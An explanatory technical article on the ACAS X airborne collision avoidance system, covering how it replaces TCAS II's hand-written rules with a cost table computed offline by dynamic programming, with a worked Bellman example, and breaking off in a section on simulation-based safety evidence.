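# ACAS X: a collision avoidance policy computed offline, and the evidence that it is safe

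## What ACAS X does and what it replaces

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. They track nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible within the next half minute or so, give the pilot an instruction such as "climb" or "level off". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded development since 2009, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory did much of the design work. The airliner version is the intended successor to TCAS II, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners around the world have had to carry since the early 2000s. Pilots would notice little difference, because the displays and most of the spoken commands are the same. Engineers wrote TCAS II's rules for choosing commands by hand, whereas for ACAS X a computer scored each possible instruction in each situation in advance, and the aircraft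 carries the scores in a table.

Both systems are a last resort. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes collision avoidance as the third layer of protection, after the planning of airspace and traffic flows and the work of controllers who keep aircraft apart. The equipment works independently of anything on the ground, but it depends on the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers interrogation signals with the aircraft's altitude. It gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off.

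### One encounter

In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) simulated both systems in an encounter typical of US airspace. The aircraft carrying the collision avoidance system, called the ownship, is descending. The other aircraft, called the intruder, has no such system. It climbs towards the ownship and then levels off, on a path that crosses the ownship's at a right angle.

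About once a second, the ownship's equipment updates its estimate of the intruder's range, bearing and altitude. If the two aircraft keep converging, the crew will normally hear "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for the intruder and get ready, but does not tell them to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells them what vertical speed to fly or avoid. The standard assumption is that a pilot reacts to a first resolution advisory within five seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. If the intruder also carries a system, the two systems exchange messages over a data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

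In the simulated encounter, TCAS II first issued an instruction to descend through the intruder's altitude. It then reversed to a climb, weakened the climb to a level-off, and announced "clear of conflict" well after the two aircraft had passed. ACAS X issued its first advisory slightly later, a level-off that the pilots had intended anyway, and announced "clear of conflict" shortly after the closest approach. The developers of ACAS X chose this example, so it does not show how common this behaviour is.

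Both systems exist to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Most of the safety figures for ACAS X are counts of NMACs in simulation.

### How TCAS II selects an advisory

TCAS II bases its warnings more on time than on distance. In 1956 John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix, proposed that a warning should depend on the range between two aircraft divided by the speed at which the range is shrinking, a quantity engineers call tau. Using tau gives pilots the same time to avoid a fast jet as a slow light aircraft, whereas a fixed distance would leave much less time to avoid the jet.

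Plain tau fails when two aircraft drift together slowly, since they can be very close while the computed time is still long. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version:

modified tau = (r − D²/r) / c

Here r is the range, c is the closing speed and D is a safety distance. Above 20,000 feet, D is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory and the time threshold is 35 seconds. The correction makes little difference for two jets closing at 900 knots, which reach the threshold at about 8.9 nautical miles, compared with 8.75 using plain tau. At a closing speed of 60 knots, aircraft reach it at about 1.4 nautical miles, compared with 0.6 using plain tau.

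An intruder must also fail an altitude test. It fails if it is already within a set vertical distance of the ownship, or if the two aircraft will reach the same altitude within a time limit. The thresholds depend on a sensitivity level, which rises with the ownship's altitude. EUROCONTROL gives these values:

| Ownship altitude (feet) | Sensitivity level | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | Safety distance D for a resolution advisory (nautical miles) | Vertical threshold for a resolution advisory (feet) |
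|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 2 | 20 | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 3 | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 |
| 2,350 above ground to 5,000 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 5 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 6 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 7 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |
| Above 42,000 | 7 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 |

Once an intruder counts as a threat, TCAS II chooses the direction of its advisory and then the strength. It projects a climb and a descent for its own aircraft and normally chooses the one that gives more vertical separation. If that path would cross the intruder's altitude, it chooses the other direction, provided that gives enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude). It then chooses the instruction that disturbs the flight least while still giving that separation. It repeats the calculation every second,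 so an advisory can strengthen, weaken or reverse.

This core logic has many special cases. For example, the altitude test uses a shorter time limit when the ownship is level, which gives an intruder that is about to level off time to do so before an alarm sounds. Another rule suppresses the advisory when the aircraft will pass at a safe horizontal distance, unless either aircraft manoeuvres. Even so, most alerts are unnecessary. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, told a safety forum in 2014 that more than 80 percent of TCAS II alerts came from aircraft that were safely and intentionally apart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014).

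### Überlingen and the reversal rule

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried TCAS II version 7.0. The Tupolev's system issued a climb advisory and the Boeing's a descent advisory, which would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The air traffic controller did not know about either advisory and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended.

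Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory that was no longer going to provide enough vertical room, turning a descent into a climb. But it failed to do so when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other, as happens when both descend side by side. A near-collision in Japan in 2001, between two airliners with 677 people aboard, had involved the same pattern under an older version. EUROCONTROL counts eight more occurrences in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

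Version 7.1 closed the gap by reversing the complying aircraft's advisory if the other aircraft is moving against its own, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen the complying aircraft was the Boeing. The FAA stresses in its booklet on version 7.1 that pilots manoeuvred opposite to the advisory in both the German and the Japanese case. The rule was therefore a defence against pilots not following procedure, and the missing reversal was only part of the cause.

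Version 7.1 contained only a few changes, but developing and validating it took nearly six years, according to Holland and colleagues. They blame the structure of the rules, which depend closely on the particular sensors and on how traffic flies today, so a change in one place has to be checked against everything else. Castle said at the 2014 forum that only "a small set of people" really understood the TCAS pseudocode, the structured text that specifies the logic, and that every improvement depended on them.

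The standard for version 7.1 came out in June 2008, and all airliners in European airspace had to carry it from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Hand-written rules caused only part of that delay, because agreeing on a standard and refitting a fleet take years for any avionics, including ACAS X.

### A model and a cost function in place of rules

The designers of ACAS X write a statistical model of how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how far the sensors may be wrong. They also write a cost function, which assigns a number to each event they want to avoid. Castle's illustration gave a near mid-air collision (NMAC) a weight of 1 and an alert a weight of 0.01, with a reward of 0.0001 for declaring the conflict over. A computer then uses dynamic programming to calculate the expected cost of each advisory in each situation from the model and the cost function.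 In flight, the system looks up these expected costs every second and picks the advisory with the lowest one. For example, it tells the crew to level off if that advisory has an expected cost of 0.1 and staying silent has an expected cost of 0.8.

Reversals show how this changes the designers' work. The first tuned version of ACAS X issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. Holland and colleagues report that the team raised the penalty for a reversal, made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, and computed the table again. The team did not have to find a faulty branch in pseudocode, but someone still had to notice the bad behaviour in order to prohibit it with an infinite penalty. The developers also applied the lesson of Überlingen through tuning. EUROCONTROL notes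 that they adjusted ACAS Xa, the airliner version, to reverse as TCAS II version 7.1 does when two aircraft chase each other vertically.

The team went through nine rounds of tuning in fifteen months to produce a prototype for flight testing. Version 7.1 took six years, but comparing the two periods somewhat overstates how quickly ACAS X was developed, because the industry standard for ACAS Xa followed only in 2018.

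ACAS X also still uses some hand-set conditions. Some costs depend on information available only in flight, such as height above the ground, and the software adds them to the stored costs as it runs. ACAS Xa keeps TCAS II's ban on resolution advisories close to the ground, so neither system would have issued one in the 2025 Washington collision, as FlightGlobal reported from the hearing on the accident.

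### The tracker and the threat logic

ACAS X has two main software modules. The Surveillance and Tracking Module estimates where each aircraft is and how fast it is moving from sensor measurements. The Threat Resolution Module uses those estimates to select the advisory. EUROCAE (2023), the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, describes the algorithms for both modules but lets manufacturers choose the programming language and hardware.

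The ACAS X tracker passes on a set of possible states for each aircraft, each with a weight, instead of the single best guess of position and motion that the TCAS II tracker provides. The set narrows as the measurements improve. The ACAS X tracker can also use the satellite-derived positions that many aircraft broadcast, which TCAS II does not use for choosing advisories. Because a false or jammed position could cause harm, the tracker checks each broadcast against a direct interrogation of the intruder's transponder and uses the interrogation if the two disagree.

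The ACAS Xa threat logic reduces an encounter to five quantities: tau, the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the advisory now in force. It uses these to find the entry in the table. A new sensor therefore requires changes to the tracker but may not require changes to the table. Safety evidence also has to cover the tracker, because even a table proven to hold a sound advisory for every combination of the five quantities can produce an unsound one if the tracker supplies the wrong combination.

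### The variants

The family has a separate version for each kind of aircraft or operation.

| Variant | Aircraft | Direction of advisories | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | Vertical | Pilot |
| ACAS Xo | Aircraft with Xa, in special operations | Vertical | Pilot |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Vertical, horizontal or both | Autopilot or remote pilot |
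| ACAS sXu | Small drones, wingspan under 50 feet | Vertical, horizontal or both | Autopilot or remote pilot |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Standard unfinished in April 2025 | Pilot |

ACAS Xo is an optional extension of Xa. It adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or when pilots are keeping apart by eye, according to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* from ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency. Xp, a possible future variant for light aircraft, would rely entirely on position broadcasts.

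The drone versions differ most from TCAS II. In *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, Castle (2012) foresaw that drones might turn as well as climb or descend, and might respond to advisories automatically. The division between pilot and autopilot is less sharp than in the table, since some Airbus airliners can fly a TCAS II advisory on autopilot.

### Who can intervene in flight

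The designers of ACAS X fix its policy, the rule that assigns an advisory to every state, before the aircraft takes off. The system does not learn in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same advisory. A resolution advisory normally comes no more than about 35 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves no time to consult the designers. This is the limited sense in which there is no designer in the loop. In an airliner, a pilot may still refuse the advisory, and refusing can be fatal, as it was at Überlingen. On a drone with automatic response, the advisory can take effect without any human action.

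### Approved tables and prototype networks

In technical writing, the name ACAS X refers to two different things. One is the set of tables and algorithms in the published industry standards. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1. The other is a group of neural networks that researchers trained to save memory by imitating the tables of an early version of ACAS Xu. These networks became a standard test case for software that proves properties of neural networks, and papers in that field often call them "ACAS Xu".

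The networks are prototypes that only approximate the tables used to train them. A proof about their outputs does not apply to the approved airliner tables, which were optimized separately for other aircraft. The approval of ACAS Xa also does not extend to the networks.

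## How the advisories are computed in advance

Two Lincoln Laboratory reports for the FAA set out the method. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) applies it to a simplified problem, with one intruder approaching head-on and a choice between a climb and a descent. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) adds turning aircraft, pilots who respond late, noisy sensors and several intruders. The numbers below come from these research prototypes. The tables that regulators later approved have more kinds of advisory and retuned penalties, but were produced by the same kind of calculation.

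TCAS II projects each aircraft along a straight line, its single most likely path. At the other extreme, a system that alerted whenever any possible manoeuvre would lead to a collision would alert far too often. The Lincoln Laboratory method weighs the possible future paths by their probability. That takes a lot of calculation, so nearly all of it happens on the ground before the aircraft flies.

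### States, advisories and random motion

The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the probability of each possible next state is known and depends only on the present state and the action taken. Each step lasts one second. The state consists of the five quantities that the threat logic uses: the difference in altitude, the two vertical rates, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the advisory now in force. The advisory variable also records how long the pilot will take to start following the advisory.

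The actions are the advisories, plus the option of issuing none. The 2011 prototype has six advisories. A first advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. A later one can tell the pilot to climb or descend at either 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute, and the model assumes the pilot responds to it by accelerating at a third of g instead of a quarter. Not every advisory is available in every state. For example, the system cannot reverse or strengthen an advisory it has not yet issued. In the simplest version of the model, the pilot starts to manoeuvre exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one, and the fifth variable counts down this delay.

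Each second, an aircraft that is not carrying out an advisory receives a random vertical acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, about a tenth of g. The program cannot follow infinitely many accelerations, so it uses five representative cases: neither aircraft accelerates (probability one third), or one of the two accelerates up or down (probability one sixth for each of the four cases).

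This model of aircraft motion is crude because each second's acceleration is independent of the one before. A real pilot who levels off at an assigned altitude applies a steady acceleration for several seconds and then none, whereas in the model that manoeuvre occurs only as an unlikely run of similar random draws.

### Costs and the Bellman equation

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set the cost of an NMAC at 1 and of an alert at 0.01, as in Castle's illustration, with 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. Strengthening has a slightly lower cost because it disturbs the flight less than a reversal. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001, which favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed. They described these values as somewhat arbitrary. Leaving the smaller terms aside, an alert cost of 0.01 means an alert is worth giving if it lowers the probability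 of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state by starting at the end of the encounter and working backwards. The rule for each step is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The program uses the costs for k − 1 steps to calculate the costs for k steps, and repeats this back to the start of the encounter.

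The quantity in brackets is the expected cost of taking a given action now and the best actions afterwards. The cost table stores this number for every available advisory in every state.

The designers have to specify the transition probabilities before the calculation begins. Kochenderfer and colleagues also mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They thought it might not suit a system that has to be standardized and certified, because the system's behaviour would change with experience.

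### A worked example

A much smaller problem shows how the equation works. Let h be the vertical separation in hundreds of feet, limited to 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means 200 feet or more. If h is 0 when time runs out, there is a collision, and the penalty is 1.

Without an alert, the separation h changes at random. From h = 0 it stays at 0 or goes to 1, with probability 1/2 each. From h = 1 it falls with probability 1/4, stays with probability 1/2 and rises with probability 1/4. From h = 2 it falls with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays. An alert raises h by one with probability 3/4, up to the maximum of 2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The system incurs the alert cost at every step when it alerts.

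With an alert cost of 0.05 and one step left, waiting at h = 0 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, because half the time the aircraft stay level with each other and collide. Alerting is better, with an expected cost of 0.05 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.30. The same calculation gives lowest expected costs of 0.05 at h = 1 and 0 at h = 2.

With two steps left, these lowest costs replace the collision cost on the right-hand side. Waiting at h = 0 now costs 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. Alerting costs 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1625, so the system should still alert. The full set of costs for two alert costs follows.

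| Steps left | h | Wait, alert cost 0.05 | Alert, alert cost 0.05 | Wait, alert cost 0.10 | Alert, alert cost 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.1625 | 0.225 | 0.2625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.1375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

With an alert cost of 0.05, the lowest costs two steps out are 0.1625, 0.0625 and 0.0125, and the system alerts at h = 0 and h = 1. Doubling the alert cost produces a stranger policy, in which the system waits two steps out at h = 0, where the aircraft are at the same altitude, but still alerts at h = 1, where they are 100 feet apart.

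The policy waits at h = 0 but alerts at h = 1 because of the costs assigned to alerts and collisions. A single alert cannot move the aircraft from h = 0 to the safe value of 2, so the system will have to alert at the last step whatever it does now. Alerting now as well adds 0.10 to the cost and cuts the probability of a collision from 12.5 to 6.25 percent, which lowers the expected collision cost by only 0.0625. At h = 1, an early alert usually takes the aircraft straight to h = 2 and makes the second alert unnecessary. The pattern appears at any alert cost between 0.0625 and 0.125. In that range, the optimal policy accepts twice the collision risk at h = 0 to avoid one alert.

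### Odd behaviour in the real tables

Kochenderfer and colleagues found that their first policy for aircraft gave no alert when the aircraft were at nearly the same altitude and only a few seconds from their closest approach, which is when one would most expect an alert. The model assumed that pilots always take five seconds to respond, so an advisory issued four seconds before the closest approach could not change anything but would still incur a penalty. Some real pilots react faster, so withholding the alert would be unwise in practice.

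Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also pointed out that when an intruder is still far off and close to the ownship's altitude, the system delays its alert until it is clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below. They noted that when the ownship is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, the system sometimes issues a climb advisory even though the intruder is above, because there is too little time to stop the climb and pass underneath.

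Both of these make sense on reflection, but the lack of alerts in the last five seconds came from an unrealistic assumption. The optimization does not distinguish between these two kinds of result, so someone has to plot the policy, notice the odd region and work out what caused it.

### The grid and the points between

Altitudes and speeds vary continuously, so the program uses a grid of values. The 2011 prototype used relative altitudes from −1,000 to 1,000 feet in steps of 100, vertical rates from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute in steps of 250, and times from 0 to 40 seconds in steps of one. The advisory variable has 23 possible values, so there are 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million, states. A single processor core computed the table in less than a minute.

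A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. The software therefore averages the costs of each advisory at the surrounding grid points, giving nearer points more weight, and picks the advisory with the lowest average cost. It averages costs because advisories such as "climb" and "descend" cannot themselves be averaged. In the worked example with an alert cost of 0.10 and two steps left, a separation of 40 feet lies four tenths of the way from h = 0 to h = 1. The cost of waiting is then 0.6 × 0.225 + 0.4 × 0.1375 = 0.19 and the cost of alerting is 0.2075, so the system waits. The two costs are equal at 75 feet, and above that the system alerts. The boundary between two advisories can therefore lie between grid points.

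The program uses the same weighting when it builds the table. If a random acceleration carries the aircraft to a state between grid points, the program divides the probability among the neighbouring points, which introduces errors. For example, the 2011 prototype counts an NMAC only when the vertical separation is less than 100 feet, so zero is the only altitude on its grid that qualifies. A final separation of 50 feet is an NMAC, but interpolation gives it a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. A finer grid would reduce the error but take more memory and computing time.

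### Too many variables

The five variables are enough for a head-on encounter in which neither aircraft turns. For aircraft that can turn, Kochenderfer and colleagues listed eleven: relative altitude, horizontal range, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, two vertical rates, two ground speeds, two turn rates and the state of the advisory. With 21 grid values for each, the table would have 21¹¹ states, about 3.5 × 10¹⁴. Computing it at 8.7 million states per minute would take more than 75 years. The main limit on the method is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Designers deal with this by leaving variables out or breaking the problem into parts.

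ACAS X splits the problem into two smaller ones. Climbing or descending has little effect on an aircraft's horizontal motion, so the system can treat that motion as something it tracks but does not control.

The first problem is vertical motion, which the system controls. The program solves it by treating the time until horizontal separation is lost as known. It does this once for each number of seconds up to 39, and once more for anything later. In the three-dimensional version, horizontal separation is lost when the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. If the intruder is also within 100 feet vertically at that time, the cost is 1.

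The second problem is to find out how long that will take. The prototype describes the horizontal situation by the range, the relative speed, and the angle between the direction of relative motion and the bearing of the intruder. The grid over these three variables has about 730,000 states. For each state, the program works backwards to find the probability that the intruder comes within 500 feet in exactly one second, two seconds and so on. The calculation resembles the Bellman equation without the choice of action.

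In flight, the software combines the two results:

cost of advisory a = Σ Dₖ · Jₖ(v, a)

Dₖ is the probability that horizontal separation is lost in k seconds, and Jₖ(v, a) is the cost of advisory a in the vertical state v if that happens. A further term covers the chance that separation is not lost within the limit. In the worked example, suppose that h is 0, the alert cost is 0.10, and the last step is equally likely to be one or two steps away. The expected cost of waiting is the average of 0.50 and 0.225, about 0.36. The expected cost of alerting is the average of 0.35 and 0.2625, about 0.31. The system therefore alerts, although it would have waited if the last step were certain to be two steps away.

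In one simulated encounter, the prototype estimated a chance of about 40 percent that the intruder would stay more than 500 feet away horizontally for the next 40 seconds. The expected penalties were 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb, so the prototype advised the pilot to descend. When an intruder is likely to pass well to one side, the expected penalty for no advisory falls automatically, whereas TCAS II needs a separate rule to suppress alerts in that situation. The split also reduced the table from over a terabyte to about 500 megabytes.

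The split causes a problem when two aircraft fly nearly parallel and close together. They may stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for many seconds, but the model ends the encounter as soon as they get that close. To address this, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos let the vertical model run for five more steps at time zero, which also helpfully extended the alerts into the last five seconds.

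The split also works only for vertical advisories. The drone versions of ACAS X can tell aircraft to turn, which controls their horizontal motion, so these versions need a different model.

### Uncertain positions

In practice, the system has only sensor measurements of where both aircraft are, rather than the exact positions assumed so far. The 2011 study modelled the TCAS II sensor with a typical error of 50 feet in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and with the intruder's altitude rounded to 25-foot increments.

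The full version of this problem is a partially observable MDP. Solving it means finding the best action for every possible probability distribution over the states, which is usually infeasible. Acting on the most likely state is simpler, but it can ignore a serious danger that is only slightly less likely.

ACAS X uses a rule that engineers call QMDP, after the letter Q that commonly stands for the value of an action in a state. The software looks up the cost of each advisory in every state the aircraft might be in, weights the costs by the probabilities of those states, and picks the advisory with the lowest average:

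chosen advisory = argminₐ Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability that the true state is s. In the worked example with one step left and an alert cost of 0.05, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that h is 2 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0. A system that used only the most likely state, which is safe, would wait. Under QMDP, waiting costs 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 and alerting costs 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the system alerts.

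The stored costs J(s, a) are approximate because they come from a model with perfect information. QMDP accounts for present uncertainty but assumes the state will be known exactly from the next second on. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information, and it performs badly in problems where doing so matters. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected little harm here because climbing or descending hardly changes how well the sensors can locate the intruder. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't put a bound on how much the approximation worsens performance.

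### Pilots who respond late

Pilots vary in how quickly they respond, and recorded flights show that some do not follow the advisory at all. Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed five-second delay with a random one. When the system issues an advisory, the pilot spends one step entering a waiting state, then has probability p of starting to respond in each later step. The average wait is 1/p steps, so the average total delay is 1 + 1/p steps. With one-second steps, setting p to 0.25 gives an average delay of five seconds. This model also needs fewer states than a countdown because the system does not have to track how many seconds have passed.

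In the 2011 version, the pilot can instead respond in the same step as the advisory. The probability of responding at each step is 1/6 for a first advisory and 1/4 for a later one, which gives average delays of five and three seconds. The delays vary widely, however. With a probability of 1/6, about 16 percent of pilots would still not have responded after ten chances.

The system cannot observe the pilot's decision, so it uses the ownship's vertical rate to estimate the probability that the pilot is responding. This probability goes into the same weighted average as the uncertain positions. The estimate can take a while to settle. In one simulated encounter, ten seconds after the manoeuvre had begun, the prototype still assigned only a 90 percent probability that the pilot was following a strengthened advisory.

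The policy depends on how the model assumes pilots respond to advisories. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried two versions. In the simpler one, a pilot who receives a reversal stops following the old advisory at once, though they may take a while to start following the new one, so a reversal dependably stops a descent. In the more detailed version, the pilot has a 3/4 probability each second of continuing the old manoeuvre. The policy for that model reverses in a wider range of situations to allow more time for the pilot to change direction. In the part of the state space that they plotted, it also sometimes strengthens a descent, which the simpler version's policy never does there. The two policies nevertheless performed similarly in simulation.

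Neither model includes pilots who manoeuvre against the advisory, as the Tupolev crew did at Überlingen, or who respond more weakly or more strongly than expected. If a pilot behaves in a way the model does not include, the estimate of what the pilot is doing can become unreliable.

### Coordinating two equipped aircraft

The basic table is for an intruder that does not respond to advisories. If both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, their advisories need to be compatible, and this can be done in several ways.

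In theory, the best approach is to treat the two aircraft as one decision problem and compute a joint policy, which gives each aircraft an advisory in every combined state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested this on 500,000 simulated encounters in which each aircraft looked up the joint advisory independently. With perfect sensors, the estimated rate was about 0.8 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, compared with 1.2 for TCAS II. With realistic sensor errors, it rose to 16.5, about twelve times the rate for TCAS II. The two aircraft sometimes disagreed about which was higher, so each followed its part of a different joint advisory. In one example encounter, both aircraft descended.

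A simpler scheme did better. Each aircraft used the basic table, but one of them had to choose an advisory compatible with the other's. With the same sensor errors, this gave about 0.7 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, half the rate for TCAS II. It also worked with the messages that TCAS II already sends.

*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes how ACAS X coordinates two aircraft. An aircraft that decides to climb sends the other a message telling it not to climb. Normally the first aircraft to choose a direction keeps it. If both choose the same direction at once, the one with the lower transponder identification number keeps its direction and the other has to switch.

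The software applies rules like this by adding run-time costs to the stored ones. A large enough cost rules out an advisory. According to Asmar and Kochenderfer, the developers added several costs, some to the table and some at run time, to address problems found during operational assessment and tuning. One run-time cost makes an aircraft's first advisory cooperate with the other aircraft. The system also prohibits certain reversals.

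These additions make the table a less reliable guide to how the aircraft will behave. The stored costs are calculated as if the system will issue the best advisories for the rest of the encounter, but a run-time penalty may later rule one of those out. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos recognised this problem with coordination and did not expect it to do much harm.

### Several intruders

Each additional intruder would add at least two variables to the state and make the table at least a hundred times larger, so the software looks up the costs for each intruder separately, as if the others were not there, and then combines them.

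The advisory can change depending on how the system combines the costs for each intruder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give the costs at one moment in a simulated encounter with two intruders, the second of which was flying away and posed no threat. This version assigned a cost of 0.001 to an alert. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying two possible combination rules to their figures.

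| | Descend | Climb | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1 | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
| Intruder 2 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0.00695 | 0.00841 | 0.00601 |
| Larger of the two | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |

If the software adds the two intruders' costs for each advisory, staying silent has the lowest cost. If it takes the larger of the two costs instead, descending has the lowest. Adding counts the cost of alerting once for each intruder, although the pilot hears only one alert, so a harmless aircraft in the distance would delay a warning about a dangerous one. Taking the larger cost avoids this, but it can send the ownship through the gap between two intruders. Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory proposed a third rule, which adds the collision costs but counts the alert cost only once.

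In encounters with several intruders, the 2013 version of ACAS X selects a separate advisory for each intruder, which it uses in the coordination messages, and one overall advisory for the pilot. It also applies extra costs at run time in these encounters, including an incentive to declare the conflict over and restrictions on telling an aircraft caught between two others to level off.

### What is optimal

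The mathematical guarantee covers only the vertical problem, discretized on the grid, with a single intruder that ignores advisories, a known time until the loss of horizontal separation, and full knowledge of the state. For that problem, with the chosen probabilities and costs, no policy has a lower expected cost than the one computed from the Bellman equation. This holds for every state in the table and does not depend on simulation.

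The advisory a pilot hears in flight has no such guarantee. The software interpolates between grid points, averages over uncertain times and positions as if they were about to become known, and adds costs that were not part of the optimization. It may also merge the costs for several intruders. Each of these steps is an approximation, and the evidence that they work well together comes from testing.

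A policy that is optimal for its model can still do worse than hand-written rules in more realistic traffic, as the first prototype did. Kochenderfer and colleagues ran it in 500,000 simulated encounters based on radar data. It left 13.6 percent of the NMAC risk that would have existed with no system, while TCAS II left 5.5 percent. Part of the gap was due to the penalty put on alerts, since the prototype alerted in 13 percent of encounters and TCAS II in 51 percent. But the model also had no horizontal motion, treated the sensor readings as exact and could not change an advisory after issuing it. In one encounter, the prototype issued an advisory to descend below a climbing intruder and could not respond when the intruder levelled off. TCAS II strengthened its own descent advisory, and the aircraft passed safely.

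The 2011 prototype fixed these particular faults by changing the model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tried a version of dynamic programming that depends less on any one model. They specified three models with different levels of random acceleration, and the program chose the advisory whose worst expected cost across the three was lowest. This gives some protection if the designers have misjudged how much aircraft manoeuvre, but none against behaviour missing from all three models, such as a pilot who flies the opposite of the advisory.

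## Evidence from simulated encounters

Engineers cannot compare two collision avoidance systems by counting NMACs in real traffic, because NMACs are too rare. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) draws on more than 12 million flight hours of radar recordings, and even those contain too few dangerous encounters to measure the risk of collision. Engineers therefore generate millions of artificial encounters that statistically resemble real ones. They simulate each encounter without any system, with TCAS II and with ACAS X, and count the NMACs in each of the three cases.

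### Building encounters from radar data

An encounter model is a statistical model, fitted to recorded traffic, that generates realistic conflicts. Lincoln Laboratory fitted the US model to nine months of data from more than 120 radars. The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for each variable, such as vertical rate or turn rate, depend on a few other variables and on what the aircraft was doing a moment earlier.

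EUROCONTROL adapted the US model to European traffic and called the result CREME. To fit the model, engineers divide each quantity into bins and count the recorded encounters in each bin. To generate a new encounter, a program draws bins at random in proportion to the counts and builds a second-by-second track for each aircraft. For example, if the intruder was climbing in 30 of 100 recorded encounters and levelled off in 12 of those 30, the program would make the intruder climb in 30 percent of new encounters and level off in 40 percent of those.

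Many of the recorded aircraft already carried TCAS II, so some tracks include manoeuvres pilots made in response to its advisories. Leaving these in would test each system on conflicts that TCAS II had already partly resolved. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of an advisory wherever the aircraft had transmitted a message reporting it.

The European study used three sets of encounters:

| Set | Source | Purpose |
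|---|---|---|
| Radar | 1,628 recorded encounters in which at least one of the two systems would issue a resolution advisory | Alerts in ordinary traffic |
| CREME ATM | Generated from 191,114 recorded encounters, passing within 5 nautical miles | Alerts too rare to compare in the radar set |
| CREME safety | Generated from 22,876 recorded encounters that passed within half a nautical mile | Risk of an NMAC |

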